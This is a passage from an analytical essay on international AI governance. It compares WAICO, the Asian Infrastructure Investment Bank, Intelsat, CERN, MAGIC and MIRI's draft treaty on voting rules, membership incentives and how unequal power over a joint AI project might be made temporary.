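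Critics made similar predictions about an earlier international organisation founded by China, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Xi proposed in 2013. The bank has its headquarters in Beijing, and China is the depositary of its founding agreement. Its voting rules are less equal than WAICO's, since votes depend mostly on capital and China has a veto over the most important decisions. The agreement entered into force in December 2015, less than six months after the signing.

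The bank's record offers evidence for both sides. India, a rival of China, became one of its largest borrowers. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank paused its activities in Russia and Belarus, although Russia was one of its largest shareholders and a close partner of China. Both of the bank's presidents so far have been Chinese. In 2023 Bob Pickard, its Canadian communications director, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank, and Canada froze its participation. The bank denied the allegation and an internal review found no evidence for it, but an internal review could not have settled the matter for a government that doubted the bank's independence.

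WAICO lacks two checks that help to explain why the bank has sometimes performed well. First, Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the bank as founding members despite American objections and took part in the final negotiations over its rules. They also contributed capital, which gives them a reason to watch how the managers use it. Second, the bank borrows from private investors and needs a high credit rating, so careless or openly political lending would raise its borrowing costs. Without these checks, WAICO may have to rely on its more equal votes for much of the oversight that rich shareholders and lenders provide at the bank.

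### Members of both groupings

The United States failed to keep its European allies out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015. It has more to offer and to withhold in AI than it had then. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and other inputs for AI, in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO a month later. WAICO's agreement does not prohibit countries from belonging to both.

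However, according to Sytnik, the United States has drafted a warning that states could lose their place in its coalition if they also join a competing Chinese system. She stresses that the draft is a political demand and that there is no formal procedure for expulsion. Kazakhstan has broken no rule of either group. Sytnik's account warrants some caution because she is a Russian columnist describing American plans, and a government can drop or soften a draft.

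Even an unpublished warning may influence governments that have not yet decided whether to join WAICO. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica and has stayed out of WAICO, while Saudi Arabia is building its AI infrastructure through direct agreements with American companies. Neither case proves that American pressure worked, since both countries had commercial reasons to stay close to the United States. Singapore, which also takes part in Pax Silica, faces a similar choice.

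If Washington carried out the threat, a country like Kazakhstan would have to choose between access to American chips and the training, standards work and vote that WAICO offers. Many governments would probably choose the chips. WAICO would then lose some of the members that have the best alternatives to Chinese technology and are most able to vote against China. American pressure could therefore make the organisation more dependent on China.

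## Why powerful states would join, and designs that give them more control

The United States can put pressure on WAICO's members because it doesn't need WAICO, or any other international body, to build frontier models. States with leading developers can likewise stay out of any institution that follows the four principles if they dislike equal votes and binding safety rules, and the rules will then apply mainly to countries with little to regulate. A safety body without the United States and China would have covered only about one in eight of the notable AI models of 2025.

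### Joining or staying out

For the government of a leading AI state, the choice looks roughly like this:

| | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' models | Inspectors can check them, if the rivals join too | It relies on its own intelligence services |
| Its own lead | Common limits may slow its companies | Its companies set their own pace |
| Secrets | Testers may see sensitive designs, which could leak | It decides what to disclose |
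| Trade | Members buy its models and supply its chip factories | Members may restrict both |
| Influence | It helps write the rules but can lose votes | No rule binds it, but its exporters may have to meet other countries' rules |

How much safety a state gains from limiting its AI development depends on what its rivals do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Each government therefore wants its rivals bound before it accepts limits itself.

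A leading state can also found a smaller club. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) describe how scholars noticed early this century that powerful Western states, tired of being outvoted by developing countries, had turned to smaller, more flexible bodies.

Staying out has disadvantages, though. A group of countries with large markets could refuse to buy untested models, which is how jurisdictional certification is supposed to work. A government may also need help with testing. According to an India Narrative report described in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, Washington will depend on AI companies' assurances until it can assess their systems itself. An international body could provide some of that expertise, but a rich country could also hire its own testers.

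### Stone's account of informal control

Powerful states have nevertheless joined many organisations whose rules treat members fairly equally. To explain this, the political scientist Randall Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes three kinds of power. Structural power comes from having an attractive alternative outside the organisation whose use would hurt the other members. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of the organisation.

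Stone argues that these kinds of power make an exchange possible. Weaker states get more formal control in ordinary times than their size would justify, and in return they let a powerful state take temporary control of policy when its vital interests are at stake. They accept this because a state with a good alternative to the institution can't credibly promise to follow a rule that badly hurts it. But if the powerful state interferes too often, membership stops being worthwhile for the others.

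Stone's main evidence comes from the IMF. For his book *Controlling Institutions* (2011), he worked in the IMF's archives, interviewed its staff and directors, and analysed its records of loan conditions. If his theory is right, American influence should appear mainly in exceptions to the rules, for countries that matter to the United States and need money urgently. He tested this statistically and by looking closely at five crises, in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina. According to a bookseller's summary, he shows that American interests influenced the size, terms and enforcement of IMF programmes. PONARS Eurasia's *Controlling Institutions*, an account of a talk he gave about the book, quotes him as saying that the United States "runs the show" despite having a minority of the votes.

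The IMF is a favourable case for the theory because it had one dominant member, a weak board and a strong management that the United States could approach privately. Stone also studied the WTO and the EU, but did his statistical tests on IMF lending. Contributors to a 2013 journal issue that he introduced agreed that informal practices often override written rules, but disagreed about why. Kleine, who studied EU legislation, argued that governments depart from the voting rules to help one another with political difficulties at home, and that state power matters little. Chwieroth found that the IMF's staff also act informally.

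The exchange is harder to prove than the exceptions, because governments rarely make it explicit. Records can show that the United States got special treatment for a borrower, but not that other members accepted this in exchange for American participation.

Even if Stone is right about the IMF, the same exchange would be much more dangerous in an AI safety body. An IMF loan on easy terms can waste money, but the fund can be stricter next time. If a government's leading AI laboratory fails a safety test while a rival is only weeks behind, the government will want an exception more than at any other time, but the model may be too dangerous to allow one. If the body allowed such exceptions, safety would have priority only when no powerful state objected.

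Stone's theory suggests where to put the safeguards. He finds that judges are harder to influence informally because they have to give legal reasons for their decisions, whereas executives with wide discretion are easier to lobby. An AI treaty could therefore let an independent panel rule on suspensions and leave the choice of research projects to the director-general. Powerful states would still have some informal influence, but mostly over decisions that can't cause a disaster. It is uncertain whether that would be enough to keep them in the treaty, since Stone also expects a leading state to withdraw if influence becomes too difficult to exert.

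### Washington, Beijing and the middle powers

The American government has become more willing to talk about AI risks, but not to accept international rules. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit's final statement. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

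At a summit of the Pax Silica alliance in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, again rejected a global framework. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that countries should contribute to new technology through partnerships among free-market economies, without trying to control every part of the supply chain at home.

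The AI incidents of the summer changed the tone somewhat. The United States agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China, and set up a task force under Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to address AI Superintelligence risks and opportunities*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the task force would examine possible regulation and safeguards, and that the United States would work closely with allies. But on 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

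China's official position is more open. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's stance. But China gives up little by being open while the United States refuses to take part. Nobody has yet tested whether China would let foreign inspectors into its leading laboratories.

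Middle powers have fewer frontier developers and more reason to want common rules. France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, proposed a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings but could not get American support, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico. The United States asked the other six countries to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France plans to try again in December.

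The French proposal involved only seven friendly governments and no binding limits, so its failure suggests that small membership alone will not persuade the United States to join. It also gave the United States no special control, unlike the next design.

### The Intelsat model

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global network of communications satellites. Its early history is the best precedent for a leading state sharing control before it has to. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the money and technology to build a network alone. It chose to work with partners partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, was planning a system that would serve mainly rich countries. A global network also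 needed ground stations abroad.

The United States left the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations because it expected them to demand equal votes. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on estimated use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Its share could fall as members joined, but never below 50.5 percent.

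Important decisions needed 12.5 percent of votes in addition to the United States' own, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members hadn't agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

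The interim agreements obliged the United States to open talks on permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. These capped the American share at 40 percent, regardless of how much the country used the network, and created an assembly in which each state had one vote. The American company that managed the satellites lost that role after a transition that ended in 1979. By then, the United States had made the early technical choices it cared about most, and Intelsat had provided global coverage since 1969.

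Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund a joint project and ban frontier training outside it. The note is a work in progress and says many of its details are probably wrong.

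The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models, and investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

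The two-thirds requirement might not constrain the United States at all. Only countries may vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only the shares that countries held, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could meet the requirement alone. The only remaining check would be the rule that it needs the support of five of the eight other founders.

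Forethought also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founder's leadership could shut down any of them with a kill switch. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

The United States would get shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips in return for joining. Forethought expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which even the American government might want to share. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or close their markets. Such threats are hard to imagine now, but Forethought thinks governments would be more willing to make them if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence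 over it.

### A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

A laboratory modelled on CERN would give each state one vote in its council and divide the costs in proportion to national income. Countries built CERN together because few could afford its accelerators alone. A joint AI laboratory would mostly attract countries without leading AI companies. Countries that have them already have the equipment, and would be paying to help others catch up.

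CERN publishes its results, which is fairly safe for particle physics. An AI laboratory could publish research on how to test models or make them easier to understand, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be a mistake. If the laboratory kept those weights secret, its members would have equal votes over a model that most of their scientists couldn't see.

The laboratory would have more power if states gave it a monopoly on some work. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose such a monopoly for a joint laboratory that would handle very high-risk AI and be separate from the agency that sets standards. But states with strong companies would have to give up their most valuable projects, so they would probably demand more than one vote each.

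### MAGIC and A Narrow Path

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a more drastic version, in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same institution with a global cap on computing power, so that the consortium's researchers would not have to race against anyone.

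MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building stronger ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Its facility would be isolated from the internet and kept under very tight security in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Its first products would be narrow systems for science and medicine, whose results it could share with all members at almost no extra cost.

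Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. A single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. Better methods could leak and make existing large models more dangerous. Wide membership also conflicts with security, so they suggest letting many countries take part in the ban but only a few in the most sensitive research. They don't specify how members would vote, and they deliberately leave out whether governments would ever agree to the proposal, though a state giving up its own laboratories would want to know both.

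*A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding extinction from AI, differs from MAGIC mainly in its timing. Countries would first pass national laws and create institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for 20 years. International institutions, including a joint development project called GUARD with a ban on competitors, would then make these controls last. National governments could therefore act before a treaty exists, but the first country to pass strict laws would have no guarantee that its rivals would follow.

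### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would therefore stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

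The draft would give countries unequal control. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, appoint the director-general and pay for the regular budget. Each council member could veto any decision of the technical body that runs the system. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run in person. The council could invite other countries to its discussions, and could add members, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

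Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies. They want each of the two countries to be able to check the other without trusting an international staff. A useful side effect of the vetoes is that a deadlock leaves the ban in place, since both countries must consent to relaxing the limits.

A deadlock is less helpful when the rules need to become stricter. The director-general could tighten a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The council also approves challenge inspections, which investigate suspected cheating. If the council's normal consensus rule applied to them, either country could block an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence gathering.

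Other countries would accept restrictions that the United States and China could change without them. The same training limits would at least apply to those two countries, which would give up the most. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the draft's training limit. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and propose reaching it in stages.

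### The designs against the four principles

These ratings depend on rules that drafters could still change.

| Design | Safety priority | Independence | Transparency to members | Sovereign equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Partial: safety is part of the purpose, but no rule puts it first | Weak: the United States can block any decision | Partial: founders share control of the weights, but other members' rights are unclear | Weak: unequal votes, openly stated and justified |
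| CERN-style laboratory | Depends on its mandate | Fairly strong: many funders and no single veto over ordinary decisions | Strong for research, weak for dangerous models | Strong: one vote per state |
| MAGIC | Strong: work stops if a model isn't proven safe | Unclear: a neutral site but no voting rule | Weak: members see only vetted results | Unclear: equitable benefits, unspecified votes |
| MIRI's draft | Strong: a ban that is hard to relax | Very weak: two vetoes and two funders | Weak outside the council | Weak: equal limits on training, unequal control |

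MAGIC and MIRI's draft do best on safety, but they require the most from the leading states. MIRI's draft gives the two largest AI powers control in exchange, while MAGIC leaves open whether they would get it. The CERN model does best on equality and gives the United States and China the least reason to join.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that most countries will accept unequal duties if they get something for them. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire such weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Scher and colleagues say the treaty has 191 parties and credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined,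 and North Korea left.

The five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain nearly as well as the other members. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk greatly since the 1980s, mainly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but none of the five has disarmed. The other members gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

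Access to AI could give countries a reason to join, as access to reactors and medical isotopes does in the nuclear bargain. Forethought's proposal would offer countries in good standing cheap but restricted use of the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, and 10 percent of the profits. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally among countries, and half by population.

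Suppose 184 countries qualify and one of them has 1 percent of their combined population. It would hold about 0.03 percent of the equity from the half divided equally and 0.05 percent from the half divided by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year, this country would receive about $770 million, or roughly $10 per person. That would be useful to a poor government but small compensation if AI replaced much of the country's workforce. Access to the models would probably be worth more.

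Access to AI is also easier to take away than nuclear power. A country with its own reactor and a stock of fuel can keep producing electricity during a dispute, but the owner of an AI model can cut off a user in seconds. Poorer countries would need protection in the treaty, such as a right to continued service while a tribunal hears the case. Open models that pass the safety tests would protect them better, because no outsider can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers.

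The promise to disarm has no obvious equivalent in AI. The leading AI states could promise to stop training larger models, as in MIRI's draft, or to hand over control of the joint project at a later date. Either promise would be a much larger concession than granting access. Most other countries have little to bargain with, because they have no prospect of building frontier models soon and so would be giving up little. The exceptions are countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry.

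### Making a temporary privilege end

Defenders of unequal designs usually argue that founders can give up their extra power later. Intelsat did reduce the American share, but all sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Even so, American negotiators tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow has much less reason to accept such a deal, as Forethought recognises.

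The UN Security Council veto is an example of a power granted without a deadline. The five permanent members have had it since 1945, and no amendment to the Charter can remove it unless all five ratify the change.

Forethought's draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a country with a majority stake in AGI might no longer need its partners five years after its development. It could also argue that the project hadn't reached AGI yet, although an expert committee could decide that question.

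A safer treaty would reduce the founder's share automatically on fixed dates, starting well before anyone expects AGI. The American share could fall from 52 to 45 percent after three years and to 35 percent after six, unless two-thirds of the other members voted to delay a reduction. The United States would then have to persuade the other members to let it keep a larger share, and could not block the reductions on its own.

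Letting any country join would help only if new members gained power as well as duties. Intelsat admitted many countries but protected the American majority during the interim period. In MIRI's draft, any country could accept the limits, but the United States and China would decide who joined them on the council. A treaty could instead give a council seat to every country that met set conditions, such as hosting monitored chips and passing inspections.

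Severe penalties for leaving could hold a powerful founder to its promise. Members could agree in advance to stop supplying chips to a state that left, or to close their markets to its models. The founders' kill switches would add a physical deterrent, but a host government could disable the switches in its own data centres if it had enough time and nobody inspected them. If the penalties seem too severe, though, a powerful state may never join.

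The notice period involves a similar compromise. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice before a country leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends four, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. The reasoning seems to be that members should be able to respond before a country outside the agreement that starts building gains a decisive lead. With 12 months' notice, that country could have a head start of up to eight months. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and it would give the remaining members little time to persuade a founder to stay.

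Countries that want a date for the transfer of control have more to bargain with now than they will after AGI. The United States still depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and foreign researchers, and it can't yet be sure its lead will last.
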